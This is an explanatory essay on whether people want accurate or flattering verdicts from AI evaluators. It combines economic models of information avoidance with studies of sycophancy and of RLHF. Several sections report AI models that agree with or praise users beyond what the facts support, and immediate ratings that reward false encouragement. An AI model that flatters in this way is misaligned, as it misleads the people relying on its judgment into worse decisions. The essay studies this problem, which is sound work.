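# Do Users Want Correct Verdicts or Favorable Ones From AI Evaluators?

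## What does it mean to want a correct verdict rather than a favorable one?

A verdict is a judgment about a person, their work or their situation that can be right or wrong, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a warning that a plan will fail. Doctors, teachers and managers have long acted as evaluators, meaning they give verdicts. AI assistants now also give verdicts on essays, symptoms, business plans and quarrels. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI, according to a survey cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Economists and psychologists have studied for decades whether people want accurate judgments when they can get them. The question now matters in practice because companies train assistants partly on how people react to their answers.

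A writer finishes a short story and asks an AI assistant whether it is ready to submit to a magazine that reads one submission per author per year. It isn't ready, because the ending depends on something the story never establishes, and the editor will notice. The correct verdict is therefore "not ready," while the favorable verdict is "ready," which she would like to be true whether or not it is. If the story had no flaw, "ready" would be both correct and favorable, and we couldn't tell from her pleasure at hearing it which she had wanted.

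### Four measures of what the writer wants

Researchers can find out what she wants at four different moments.

| Measure | When | In the writer's case |
|---|---|---|
| What she says she wants | In general, before any particular request | She tells a friend that she wants an honest opinion |
| Advance choice | Before she knows the verdict | She picks a strict assistant or an easygoing one, or does not ask |
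| Immediate rating | Just after she hears the verdict | She gives the reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down |
| Hindsight rating | Once she knows the outcome | She scores the same reply again after the editor has answered |

Different measures can give different results. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how much different kinds of support would matter, either from an AI system or from someone close to them. People cared much less about getting emotional support and validation from AI than from a friend or relative (by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), but valued practical advice about equally from both. Yet when 500 participants in another of the team's studies tried three unlabeled assistants, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6%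 wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Because participants had already heard how each assistant reacted to their problem, their choice is closer to an immediate rating than to an advance choice.

The same person can rate a chatbot differently immediately after a conversation and in hindsight. In an experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people shopped with a chatbot for a product that had to have a certain feature, such as 8K resolution. The researchers had trained one chatbot on feedback that a language model, simulating customers, gave right after each conversation. Participants immediately rated this chatbot 3.74 out of 5 on average, but the average fell to 2.65 after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. A second chatbot, trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes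 into account, scored 3.69 and then 3.71. From the immediate ratings alone, the two chatbots would have seemed about equally good.

The writer can sincerely want a correct verdict and still reward a favorable one. She means it when she tells her friend she wants honesty, because she is thinking about the story's prospects. But on the night she finishes, she is tired and opens the easygoing assistant. It tells her the story is ready, and she gives the answer a thumbs up because, as far as she can tell, it is true and useful. She would withdraw that rating when the story was rejected.

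Liang and colleagues formalize the last step. A person's foresight value is the utility they expect given what they believe after the conversation. Hindsight value is the utility expected under a forecast that the conversation could not influence. If acceptance is worth 1 to the writer, rejection −1 and holding the story back 0, and the true chance of acceptance is 20%, then submitting is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the reply "ready" persuades her that the chance is 80%, she expects +0.6 and sincerely reports that value in her rating, even though the reply changed the belief behind it.

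Hindsight ratings have faults too. Editors sometimes reject good stories, so an evaluator can look wrong through bad luck. Hindsight is also better at exposing false encouragement than at confirming correct discouragement, because someone who follows discouraging advice may never learn whether it was right. If the assistant had answered "not ready" and the writer had not submitted the story, no letter would have arrived to confirm the verdict. Similarly, people in the shopping experiment who bought nothing learned nothing more before rating the chatbot again.

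### Content and delivery

An assistant can deliver a verdict of "ready" or "not ready" warmly or coldly. A writer who hopes for gentleness after months of work is asking for a kind delivery, not a false verdict. The assistant can be gentle by praising the dialogue, if it is good, and then explaining why the ending fails. But a study that compares a warm "ready" with a curt "not ready" cannot show whether the verdict or the tone affected the ratings.

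Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of the verdict separately from the effect of tone. Their 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which a Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either took their side or faulted them. The researchers also varied the style by having OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend while keeping the content the same (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Replies that took the participant's side earned quality ratings about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, while style made no significant difference. These participants were imagining someone else's dispute, so the results may not hold for people asking about their own. And because no reply was neutral, it is hard to know how much of the difference came from participants liking approval and how much from their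 disliking blame.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, got a more tangled result. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either came round to the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and that was either complimentary or neutral in manner. With a complimentary chatbot, agreement made the replies seem less authentic (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale). With a neutral one, agreement made them seem more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). Dry agreement apparently passes for independent judgment in a way that gushing agreement does not. I would not lean hard on the numbers, however

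The two factors overlapped because the instructions for the complimentary manner included "You're absolutely right!", which conveys a verdict as much as a tone. Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner (4.97 against 4.81).

Agreement itself feels warm, which is part of the difficulty. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants identical instructions on tone, but people still felt more emotionally supported by the agreeing one than by the neutral one. Changing a model's tone can also change the content of its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts, and by about 11 points when the user also stated a mistaken belief. A writer who asks only for kindness may therefore also get a more lenient verdict.

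### How ratings train assistants, and what sycophancy is

Her thumbs up can matter beyond one conversation. Developers collect records of which AI answers people preferred, often from pairwise comparisons, one of the feedback types that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. They use this preference data to train a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant toward higher scores. Liang and colleagues point out that this procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies mostly on immediate assessments.

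The raters who supply the comparisons may have nothing at stake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets. The tilt toward more agreeable answers was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset where crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, 8.6 points where visitors to an open website voted on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points where annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time. A crowdworker playing the part of a writer hasn't submitted a story to a magazine, so even a large tilt in that kind of data would be little direct evidence of what a writer who has submitted one wants.

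Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts support. Researchers have used the word in different ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it from Cotra's 2021 description of people who aim at short-term happiness whatever the consequences, to later work on models that repeat a user's preferred answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement, such as accepting a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5, from praise, such as complimenting the user. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions two researchers who swapped "sycophancy" for "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper.

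*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that must all hold for an answer to be sycophantic: the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift damages the answer's accuracy, independence or completeness. Suppose a writer mentions that she thinks her story is finally done. An assistant meets all three conditions if it then approves the story and leaves out the broken ending, but not if it congratulates her on finishing and points out the problem. Even a correct answer can be sycophantic on this test, if the assistant approves a sound draft because she sounded hopeful and never examines it.

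### Avoiding a verdict, choosing leniency, enjoying good news

Three behaviors are often mistaken for a preference for favorable verdicts. The writer might avoid a verdict by never asking for one, choose an evaluator she expects to be lenient, or ask a strict evaluator and be delighted when the verdict is "ready."

Delight at a favorable verdict is weak evidence that a person didn't want a correct one, because someone who cares only about the truth still hopes that the truth is good. A person who cannot check a verdict will also often take it at face value. Cheng and colleagues found that participants frequently described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Some of the high ratings may therefore come from people who wanted accuracy and thought they had received it.

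Choosing a lenient evaluator is more telling, but only if she knows it is lenient. An assistant that approves every draft gives her no information about this one. If she knows that and still picks it for her own guidance, she is avoiding a verdict even though she appears to ask for one. If she believes the assistant is strict, choosing it doesn't show that she is reluctant to hear the truth.

People who refuse to ask for a verdict also give up the chance of a favorable one, so their refusal is harder to explain as a simple desire for praise. But many people have more ordinary reasons for not asking, such as lack of time.

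### Which refusals count as avoidance

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, calls avoidance "active" when a person knows that the information is available and either has free access to it or would turn it down even if it were free. A writer who cannot afford a professional editor is therefore not actively avoiding the editor's opinion, unless she would also refuse it for free. Cost usually makes such cases hard to judge, and people can use it as an excuse, even to themselves. A cheap AI assistant that answers in seconds removes much of that excuse.

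In the narrow sense, information avoidance means preventing or delaying the arrival of available information that may be unwelcome. Golman and colleagues cast the net wider, to include any behavior or mental process that keeps a person from the conclusions an unbiased look would lead to. They sort the methods into five:

- Physical avoidance is simply not looking, as when an author whose paper has been rejected leaves the reviewers' comments unread.
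- Inattention means having the information at hand and not attending to it. In a 1967 experiment by Brock and Balloun, listeners could press a button to clear static from a recorded speech. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech denying the link between smoking and cancer than one supporting it.
- Biased interpretation means taking the information in and drawing a convenient conclusion. Babcock and colleagues (1995) paid negotiators to predict a judge's ruling accurately. Those who knew which side they were on before reading the case made more biased predictions than those who found out afterwards.
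- Forgetting can be selective. Shu and Gino (2012) found that participants who had cheated on a task recalled fewer items from a moral code, even when the researchers paid them to remember.
- Self-handicapping spoils the test itself. Berglas and Jones (1978) praised people for their answers to questions that had no solution, then offered them a choice of drugs before a second test. These people were more likely than others to pick the drug that would supposedly impair their performance.

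Choosing a strict evaluator in advance is imperfect evidence that someone wants a correct verdict, because they can still ignore the verdict, interpret it in a biased way or forget it. For example, a writer can choose a strict assistant, read that her manuscript is "not ready", and decide that software does not understand literary fiction. Her choice would suggest that she wanted the truth, even though the verdict did not change her mind.

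The review also sorts avoidance by cause. A person first gets a hint of what the information might be, then decides whether to look, and later may act on what they know. Looking can improve the later decision, which gives the information instrumental value. It can also change how the person feels. Belief utility is the pleasure or distress of holding a belief, apart from any decision based on it. Avoidance is hedonic when the aim is to escape the feeling, and strategic when ignorance helps to steer what someone does later. For example, a speaker might skip the recording of an earlier talk to protect her confidence, or a union leader might not poll members about an offer so that he can bargain harder.

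The writer already suspects that her ending is weak. She hasn't mailed the story yet, so a verdict could still save her only submission of the year. Under standard economic theory, she has no reason to refuse it unless ignorance gives her some strategic advantage. If she had already mailed the story, a verdict could no longer change that decision, and she would lose little by declining it.

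## Why would anyone turn down free and accurate information?

Suppose the writer has not yet mailed her story and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is good. Submitting it is worth 10 to her if it is good and −10 if it is weak, and holding it back to revise is worth 0. Without a verdict, submitting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 on average, the same as revising. If an evaluator always gives her the correct verdict, she submits if it is "good" and revises if it is "weak". Her average is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the verdict is worth 5 to her.

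The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result behind this calculation in the early 1950s. One source of information is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise. For example, someone could garble an honest assistant's verdicts by changing "weak" to "good" for a randomly chosen fifth of the weak drafts. Blackwell showed that a person who acts sensibly on what she knows does at least as well, on average, with the original source as with any garbling of it, whatever decision she faces, because she can always add the noise herself. Having no information is the extreme case of a garbling, and she can imitate it by ignoring what she hears, so free information cannot leave her worse off on average.

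The result depends on the assumptions that nobody else reacts to what she knows, that she cares about outcomes and not about her beliefs as such, that she updates her beliefs correctly, and that her preferences stay the same over time. Every theory of why people refuse free information drops at least one of these assumptions.

### Hope and dread

A writer who mails a story to an editor spends weeks hoping or worrying before she hears back. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended the standard theory to include such feelings, so that a person's well-being today depends partly on what she expects to happen later.

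Suppose the writer in the example also gets a belief utility of k√p, where p is her belief that her draft is good and k measures how much she cares. The square root means that going from 0 to 25% adds as much pleasure as going from 25% to 100%. Without a verdict she has k√0.5, or about 0.71k. With an honest verdict she has k half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 0.5k. The verdict therefore lowers her average belief utility by about 0.21k but adds 5 through better decisions, so she wants it as long as k is below about 24.

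A k of 24 is a high threshold, because it means she values being sure her draft is good, rather than sure it is weak, at more than the 20 points between a successful submission and a failed one. But once she has mailed the story, the verdict has no practical use to her, and any k above zero is enough to make her refuse it. The model therefore predicts that people will refuse information most often when they can do least about it, as with the genetic test for Huntington's disease, which is incurable.

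*Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (Köszegi, 2006) explains in a footnote that a person cannot expect information to move her average belief, so whether she likes receiving it depends only on the shape of her utility from beliefs. She avoids information if extra confidence adds less and less pleasure, as with a square-root function, and seeks it if extra confidence adds more and more. Suppose instead that her utility is kp, where p is her confidence, starting at 0.5, and k is how strongly she feels about it. An honest verdict would then leave her average utility unchanged at 0.5k, so she would accept it however much she loved good news.

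Her choice also depends on how likely she thinks the draft is to be good. If she gives it only a 25% chance, an honest verdict gains her 2.5 through better decisions but loses her 0.25k in feelings, so she refuses it if k is above 10. A writer with a k of 15 would ask for a verdict on a draft she gave a 50% chance of being good, but decline one on a draft she gave a 25% chance. This fits the common observation that people avoid news they expect to be bad.

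The fit is only partial, however. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources*, consider a patient who always prefers the more accurate test when fairly sure of being healthy and the less accurate one when fairly sure of being ill. They show that no belief utility of this kind can produce that pattern. For example, at 90% confidence and a k of 15, the writer accepts a fully accurate verdict but refuses a vague one that couldn't change her decision, because it carries only emotional risk. Golman and colleagues' summary of the finding, that a dislike of information cannot depend on prior beliefs, is slightly too strong, since the writer's choice between a full verdict and none does depend on them.

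### Pride and the right moment to stop

The writer might care less about the story's fate than about what it implies about her. In Köszegi's model, a person can collect as many free signals about her ability as she likes before choosing between a safe option and an ambitious one that rewards her only if her ability is high enough. She gets "ego utility" only when she believes she is good enough for the ambitious option. While her opinion of herself is low, another signal can only help, so she keeps looking. Once her opinion is favorable, another signal could take that utility away, so she may stop.

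This stopping rule can make people overconfident even though each reasons correctly. Imagine 100 writers, half of them with good drafts. Each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her draft is good, reads comments one at a time, and stops when her estimate reaches two-thirds or falls to zero. Seventy-five end up at two-thirds and 25 at zero. The average estimate is still 50%, but 75 writers now think they should submit and only 50 have good drafts. Köszegi also proves that such a person prefers to receive the same information in smaller pieces, which give her more chances to stop at a flattering point.

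Pride can also make people timid. A writer who thinks she is just good enough may not submit her story if doing so would reveal a lot about her talent, because she wants to protect that opinion. In the model, people who care more about their self-image are more overconfident on average, yet less likely to try a task that would reveal their ability. After a disappointing first attempt, the effect can reverse. The writer may try again even though success is unlikely, because it would restore her opinion of herself.

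### Confidence that keeps people working

A person can have good reason to refuse a verdict even if her beliefs give her no pleasure. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) assumes that people have weak willpower. They plan to work hard tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, they give more weight to the effort than to the distant reward.

Suppose publishing a novel is worth 100 to a writer and the effort of finishing it is a loss of 30. Planning ahead, she wants to do the work if the chance of publication is above 30%. When the time comes to work, she gives the future reward half its weight, so she works only if the chance is above 60%. If the chance is between 30% and 60%, she will quit a project she had wanted to finish.

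Now suppose her true chance is either 50% or 90%, with equal probability. If she doesn't know which, she estimates 70% and does the work, which is worth 70 − 30 = 40 from the planner's point of view. If she learns the truth, she works at 90%, for a gain of 60, but quits at 50%, for a gain of 0. The average is 30, which is 10 less than if she hadn't known, so the planner would be right to refuse the accurate information.

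If her chance were either 10% or 90%, the same reasoning would lead her to seek feedback. Her estimate would be 50%, which is too low to get her started, so a verdict could only help. Bénabou and Tirole show more generally that if one person refuses information to protect her motivation, anyone with higher initial confidence will refuse it too, because they have more to lose. The exception is someone so confident that no news could stop her, who has no reason to care either way. Without a willpower problem, Blackwell's result holds again and information is always worth having.

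They list two other uses of confidence. People enjoy it, as in the models above, and it can help them persuade others. For example, a writer who believes in her novel may find it easier to convince an agent.

### Curiosity and attention

All of these theories have trouble explaining why people want news they can't use. If the writer's belief utility is k√p, she should refuse any verdict on a story already in the mail, yet many people in her position would look. Golman and colleagues object that all models in which disappointment outweighs elation predict far more avoidance than researchers observe. In an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter, participants even paid to learn which of several situations they were in, even though the same choice was best in all of them.

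*Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge* (Golman and Loewenstein, 2014) adds two motives. The first is curiosity, the wish to close a gap in one's knowledge for its own sake. The second is that people like thinking about some subjects more than others, and a verdict draws their attention to its subject. In the example, a writer whose story is in the mail looks if her curiosity outweighs the 0.21k loss in feelings from looking. Experiments in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) support both motives. People were more inclined to get information when the question had come up recently, when they expected good news, and when the information seemed important, even if they couldn't act on it.

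Attention, unlike beliefs alone, also explains why people look again at good news they already know. Golman and colleagues report that Sicherman and colleagues found investors were more likely to check their accounts several times over a weekend when the market had gone up. The market was closed, so they learned nothing new by checking again. Similarly, a writer may reread an approving verdict she has already taken in.

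### When being fooled pays

So far the writer has chosen between an honest verdict and no verdict. Suppose instead that an assistant calls every draft "good" and that she believes the verdict is honest. She becomes certain that her draft is good and submits it. She earns 10 half the time and loses 10 the other half.

| | Average real payoff | Average belief utility | Payoff she expects just after the verdict |
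|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 0 | 0.71k | 0 |
| Honest verdict | 5 | 0.5k | 10 or 0, so 5 on average |
| Undetected flattery | 0 | k | 10 |

Flattery gives her a total of k, and honesty gives her 5 + 0.5k, so flattery leaves her better off once k is above 10, even after counting the rejections. She prefers an honest verdict to none until k reaches about 24. When k is between 10 and about 24, she therefore asks for honesty, sincerely and without confusion, even though being fooled would leave her better off.

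The upper limit depends on the square root. If her belief utility were kp instead, she would never refuse an honest verdict, and the upper limit would disappear. The lower limit depends only on how much better she feels when she is sure the draft is good than when she is sure it is weak. A person can therefore welcome every honest test and still be happier with undetected flattery.

The calculation overstates the benefit of flattery because it counts her feelings only while she waits for the editor, and assumes that afterwards she feels the same about a weak draft however she found out. People tend to take a bad result harder when they thought it unlikely. If the shock of an unexpected rejection makes her worse off by a further d, flattery beats honesty only when k is above 10 + d. If d is above about 14, there is no value of k at which she asks for honesty but would gain from being fooled.

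### Why an immediate rating rewards good news

When k is zero, the writer cares only about whether the story succeeds. If she rates the evaluator just after the verdict, and her rating tracks the payoff she now expects, the flatterer always gets a 10. The honest evaluator gets a 10 when the draft is good and a 0 when it is weak, for an average of 5. She therefore rates the flatterer twice as high on average, even though she has no taste for flattery. Her actual payoff averages 0 with the flatterer and 5 with the honest evaluator.

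Liang and colleagues describe the same gap when they distinguish foresight value from hindsight value. In the example, good news also earns the reward whether or not it is true. An honest verdict of "weak" scores 0, even though it has saved a hopeful writer from a failed submission.

The bias depends on how people rate, however. A writer who had planned to submit anyway could rate each verdict by the difference it made. "Good" would change nothing, and "weak" would spare her a loss of 10. The honest evaluator would then average 5 and the flatterer 0, and she could rate them without waiting for the editor. Asking raters "How much did this answer change what you will do, and for the better?" might therefore correct part of the problem, though it would also reward an assistant for talking people out of good plans.

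### Why a known flatterer cannot raise her hopes

A flattering assistant loses its advantage when the writer knows that it flatters. If it approves every draft, she learns nothing from hearing "good" and still believes that her draft has a 50% chance of being good. If it approves all good drafts and half of the weak ones, it approves three-quarters of all drafts, and two-thirds of those are good. Her belief rises to 67% when she hears "good" and falls to zero when she hears "weak". Her average belief is 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0 = 50%, the same as before she heard the verdict.

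This holds for any evaluator whose habits she knows, if she updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The expected value of her new belief then equals her old belief, a property that *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes as fundamental. So the more often an evaluator gives good news, the less each piece of good news can raise her belief.

An assistant can change what a writer does even when she knows it flatters. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) find that a prosecutor can choose evidence that makes a fully rational judge convict more often. Bayes's rule fixes the judge's average belief, but not how often that belief is strong enough to convict. In the same way, the assistant that approves half of the weak drafts gets the writer to submit 75% of the time instead of 50%. Köszegi's writers influence themselves similarly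 when they stop reading comments at a flattering moment.

The theory also gives no reason to pick a lenient evaluator over a tough one. Eliaz and Spiegler imagine a PhD student choosing a thesis advisor. An objective advisor always tells the truth, a lenient one sometimes calls a weak thesis good, and a tough one sometimes calls a good thesis weak. The student ranks the lenient advisor first and the tough one last, as many real students might.

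The writer would choose differently. Suppose a lenient assistant approves a fifth of weak drafts and a tough one rejects a fifth of good ones. Both are worth 4 to her in real payoffs, against 5 for an honest assistant. Her belief utility is about 0.55k with the lenient assistant, 0.64k with the tough one and 0.5k with the honest one. She prefers the tough assistant to the lenient one because she can be certain a draft is good when it says so, but can still have some hope for a draft it calls weak, and hope is most valuable to her when she has little. If k is above about 7, she would choose the tough assistant even over the honest one.

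A differently shaped curve could make a writer rank the lenient evaluator first, but not because she likes to think well of her work. A second writer, with belief utility of k√p − 2kp, would rather be certain that her draft was weak than certain that it was good. Yet she ranks all evaluators exactly as the first writer does, because no evaluator can change the average of p, so the extra term lowers her expected utility by the same amount with each one. Eliaz and Spiegler prove the general result that two people who disagree about which belief is desirable can have identical preferences among sources of information. They consider three ways to fix the theory and favor giving up the assumption that people update by Bayes's rule.

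### What a taste for flattery requires

Someone may persistently prefer a flattering evaluator because she doesn't know it is biased, because she knows but deceives herself, or because she values the praise itself, regardless of what she learns from it about the draft.

Bias is easier to detect when a person uses the same evaluator often. If half of a writer's drafts are good, an honest assistant has about a one in a thousand chance of approving ten in a row, so a streak like that suggests bias. But she has to notice the streak, and most people see too few verdicts on comparable work to be sure.

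People can flatter themselves without anyone else's help. In *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), people hold the beliefs that make them happiest on average over time, weighing the pleasure of looking forward to success against the harm of acting on false hopes. A little optimism nearly always makes them better off. Suppose that hopeful beliefs make the writer stop revising too early, and that the loss grows with the square of the error. Optimism one-tenth as large gives her about a tenth of the pleasure but only a hundredth of the loss. Her beliefs become more accurate when mistakes do more harm.

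Such a person need not refuse a verdict, because she can hear it and still overrate her chances without being aware of any bias. But in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people cannot believe in the impossible. Someone can be too hopeful about a lottery ticket, but not about a lottery she never entered. Similarly, she can stay too optimistic about her draft if the verdict leaves some doubt, but not if it conclusively proves the draft is weak.

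Bénabou and Tirole are more skeptical about how well people can fool themselves. In their model, a person can make herself more likely to forget bad news, for example by avoiding reminders of it, but she knows that she does this. If she knows that she forgets half of the times she hears "weak", then when she remembers no criticism she can be only 67% confident that there was none. Even when there was none, she can't be certain of it, just as a writer can't be certain that praise from a known flatterer is deserved. The two models differ mainly in how much people know about their own biases, and a taste for flattery is much easier to explain if they know little.

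People can enjoy praise for its own sake, even when it doesn't change what they believe. A tired writer may enjoy kind words from an assistant she knows is kind to everyone, much as she enjoys music, and still think her chance of success is 50%.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A single refusal fits almost any of these theories, so researchers have to change the circumstances and see how often people still refuse. For example, they can offer the verdict after writers have mailed their stories. Writers who are protecting their feelings should then refuse more often, because the verdict has lost its practical use. Those protecting their motivation should refuse less often, provided the verdict on this story has little bearing on their next one.

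Another way to tell these motives apart is to have her bet on a stranger's story, with the same payoffs. She would still hope to win, so hope and dread would still make her avoid the news. Ego utility would no longer give her a reason to avoid it, because the verdict would not be about her.

The theories also differ in how people's expectations affect whether they refuse information. The square-root model predicts more refusals among people who expect bad news. Bénabou and Tirole predict more among people confident enough to be working already, and Köszegi predicts that a person keeps asking after bad news and stops after good. Researchers can test these predictions in the laboratory by giving people a hint about their score before offering them the rest. They can test for the optimism that Brunnermeier and Parker describe by paying people for accurate forecasts, since forecasts should move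 closer to the truth when mistakes cost more money.

The most useful way to study why people choose a flattering assistant is to tell them that it approves nine out of ten drafts regardless of quality, let them choose again, and pay them to predict how their drafts will do. If they switch to a stricter assistant, they had mistaken the flattery for honest judgment. If they stay and still predict better results when the assistant approves a draft, they are deceiving themselves. If they stay but its approval doesn't change their predictions, they want the praise itself.

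## How do people treat accurate news about their own ability in experiments?

We would expect people who like to think well of themselves to refuse some honest verdicts and misread others. Surveys cannot easily show whether they do, because a majority of people can have good reason to rate themselves above the median. In one well-known survey, 88% of American drivers rated themselves safer than the median driver. Suppose that half of all drivers are safe and that only unsafe drivers have accidents. Anyone who has never had an accident then has good reason to think she is probably safe, and such drivers are a majority. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) use this example in *Managing Self-Confidence* to explain why researchers need to track how people's beliefs change as they receive news.

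Experimenters give people news about themselves that is true more often than not, and tell them exactly how reliable it is. They then compare how far each person's belief moves with how far it should move under Bayes's rule.

### Ranking intelligence and looks

Rao and Eil, in *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), studied two qualities that most people care about, intelligence and beauty. Participants took an IQ test, and other participants rated their looks, which gave each person a rank from 1 to 10 within a group. The experiment then went as follows:

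1. Participants stated how likely they thought they were to hold each of the ten ranks, and earned more money the more accurate these probabilities were.
2. They learned whether they ranked above or below another member of the group, picked at random.
3. They stated their probabilities again, and went through the comparison and the restatement twice more.
4. They said how much they would pay to learn their true rank, or how much someone would have to pay them to hear it.

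The same comparison should affect people differently depending on what they already believe. Suppose someone thinks she is equally likely to hold any of ten ranks, so her expected rank is 5.5. If she hears that she ranks below a random member, her expected rank should change to about 7.3 under Bayes's rule. Someone who is sure she is either first or second, with equal probability, would learn from the same news that she is second, and her expected rank would change by only half a place.

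After good news, participants' new beliefs were fairly close to these calculations. After bad news, they paid little attention to how strong the evidence was, and their new beliefs were much harder to predict. They also became averse to learning more. In a control task, where the rank had nothing to do with intelligence or looks, whether the news was good or bad affected neither how they updated their beliefs nor how interested they were in further information.

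Bad news usually contradicts what people believe about themselves, so they might resist it simply because it is unexpected. Rao and Eil could separate the effect of news being unexpected from the effect of it being bad, because some participants expected a low rank and bad news confirmed their belief. Participants' responses depended on whether the news was good or bad, and its agreement with their beliefs had no effect by itself.

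### How far a verdict moves people

Mobius and colleagues asked a simpler question of a larger group. They gave students at a large private university four minutes to answer up to 30 logic questions online, then asked each student how likely she was to be in the top half of those who took the same version. To get an honest answer, they asked her to name the probability x that would make her indifferent between two ways to win $3: with probability x, or if she was in the top half. A student who is 60% confident does best by answering 60%, whether or not she likes taking risks.

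Each student then received four reports on her performance. Each report came from one of two imaginary robots, chosen with equal probability. "Wise Bob" always told the truth and "Joke Bob" answered "top" or "bottom" at random, so a report was correct 75% of the time. After each report, the student stated her probability again.

The main analysis covers 656 students. On average, they revised their beliefs by only about a third as much as Bayes's rule required, which economists call conservatism. They also showed asymmetry, responding more to good reports (an estimated 37% of the correct amount for "top") than to bad ones (30% for "bottom").

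For a student who starts at 50%, a "top" report should raise her confidence to 75%, and a "bottom" report should lower it to 25%. The estimated responses would move her only to 60% or 42%. The difference between her responses to good and bad news is therefore small compared with how much she underreacts to both, but it accumulates over several reports. Of the 656 students, 224 received two reports of each kind, which should have left their confidence unchanged. Instead, it rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points.

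These errors cost the students money, because their payment depended on the beliefs they reported. A perfect user of Bayes's rule would have earned more than someone who reported beliefs at random, and the students lost 36% of that difference. The stakes were small, however, and a person deciding whether to change careers might take more care.

Mobius and colleagues explain both conservatism and asymmetry by extending Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people choose how optimistic to be. In the extended model, a person decides at the outset how much weight to give to good and bad news. Giving good news extra weight keeps her confidence up, but it also makes her beliefs swing more, and if her ability is low, an upward swing may lead her into a serious mistake. Reacting less to all news steadies her beliefs, so the two biases complement each other.

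### Pride or poor arithmetic?

People also misjudge probabilities that have nothing to do with themselves. In laboratory tasks from the 1960s, participants guessed which of two urns a set of colored balls had come from, and they often revised their guesses too little. Mobius and colleagues therefore needed to show that their students were protecting their self-image, not just struggling with the calculation.

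The paper offers two pieces of evidence. Students who scored in the top half of the quiz were presumably better at reasoning, yet they underreacted to the reports and favored good news over bad as much as the rest did. A month later, some of the students repeated the task with reports about a robot's performance instead of their own. Each student began with about the same confidence in the robot as she had once had in herself. The students' responses to the reports roughly doubled, to 79% of the correct amount for good news and 69% for bad.

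The robot comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. It uses only students who saw the same sequence of reports about themselves and about the robot, changed their beliefs at least once, and never changed them in the wrong direction. That leaves 160 belief changes, eight from each of 20 students. Among them, good news did not have a significantly greater effect than bad news even when the reports were about themselves. When Mobius and colleagues included all 60 students who had seen matching sequences, responses to reports about the robot were no closer to Bayes's rule than responses to reports about the students themselves. The students also reacted about twice as strongly to good news about the robot as to bad news, a difference that pride is unlikely to explain.

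The larger group includes students who may have misunderstood the task or clicked carelessly, so leaving them out is defensible. The published version of *Managing Self-Confidence* still concludes that both biases, conservatism and asymmetry, are much weaker when self-image is not at stake. But the evidence that pride causes the conservatism is stronger than the evidence that it causes the asymmetry.

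Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, challenged both explanations. He compared how participants updated their beliefs about events that reflected on them, events that affected only their earnings, and events that gave them no reason to hope for either answer. Their updating was conservative and asymmetric to the same degree in all three cases. If the asymmetry appears even when people don't prefer either answer, a wish for good news cannot be the cause.

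In a 2017 working paper, Coutts reported the surprising result that people gave more weight to bad news than to good. He attributed part of this pattern to a new form of confirmation bias, in which the order of the news affected how people responded to it. People also adjusted their beliefs too little, which he attributed to those who did not change their stated belief at all. Even so, participants' final beliefs were close to what Bayes's rule would have produced.

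Many of Mobius and colleagues' students also left their answers unchanged. After any given report, about 36% gave the same probability as before, and 16% never changed it throughout the experiment. Some may have been defending their self-image, while others may not have bothered to work out a new number. When the researchers excluded all the unchanged answers, they still found that students gave extra weight to good news, so this kind of inattention does not explain it.

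Experiments with purely financial news also give little support to the idea that people favor good news in general. When participants stood only to gain or lose money, their updating was close to Bayes's rule on average, and neither the participants as a whole nor any sizable group of them favored good news. This is a problem for theories in which hope of any kind distorts beliefs, but less so for theories about pride, because a lottery result is not evidence about the person who holds the ticket.

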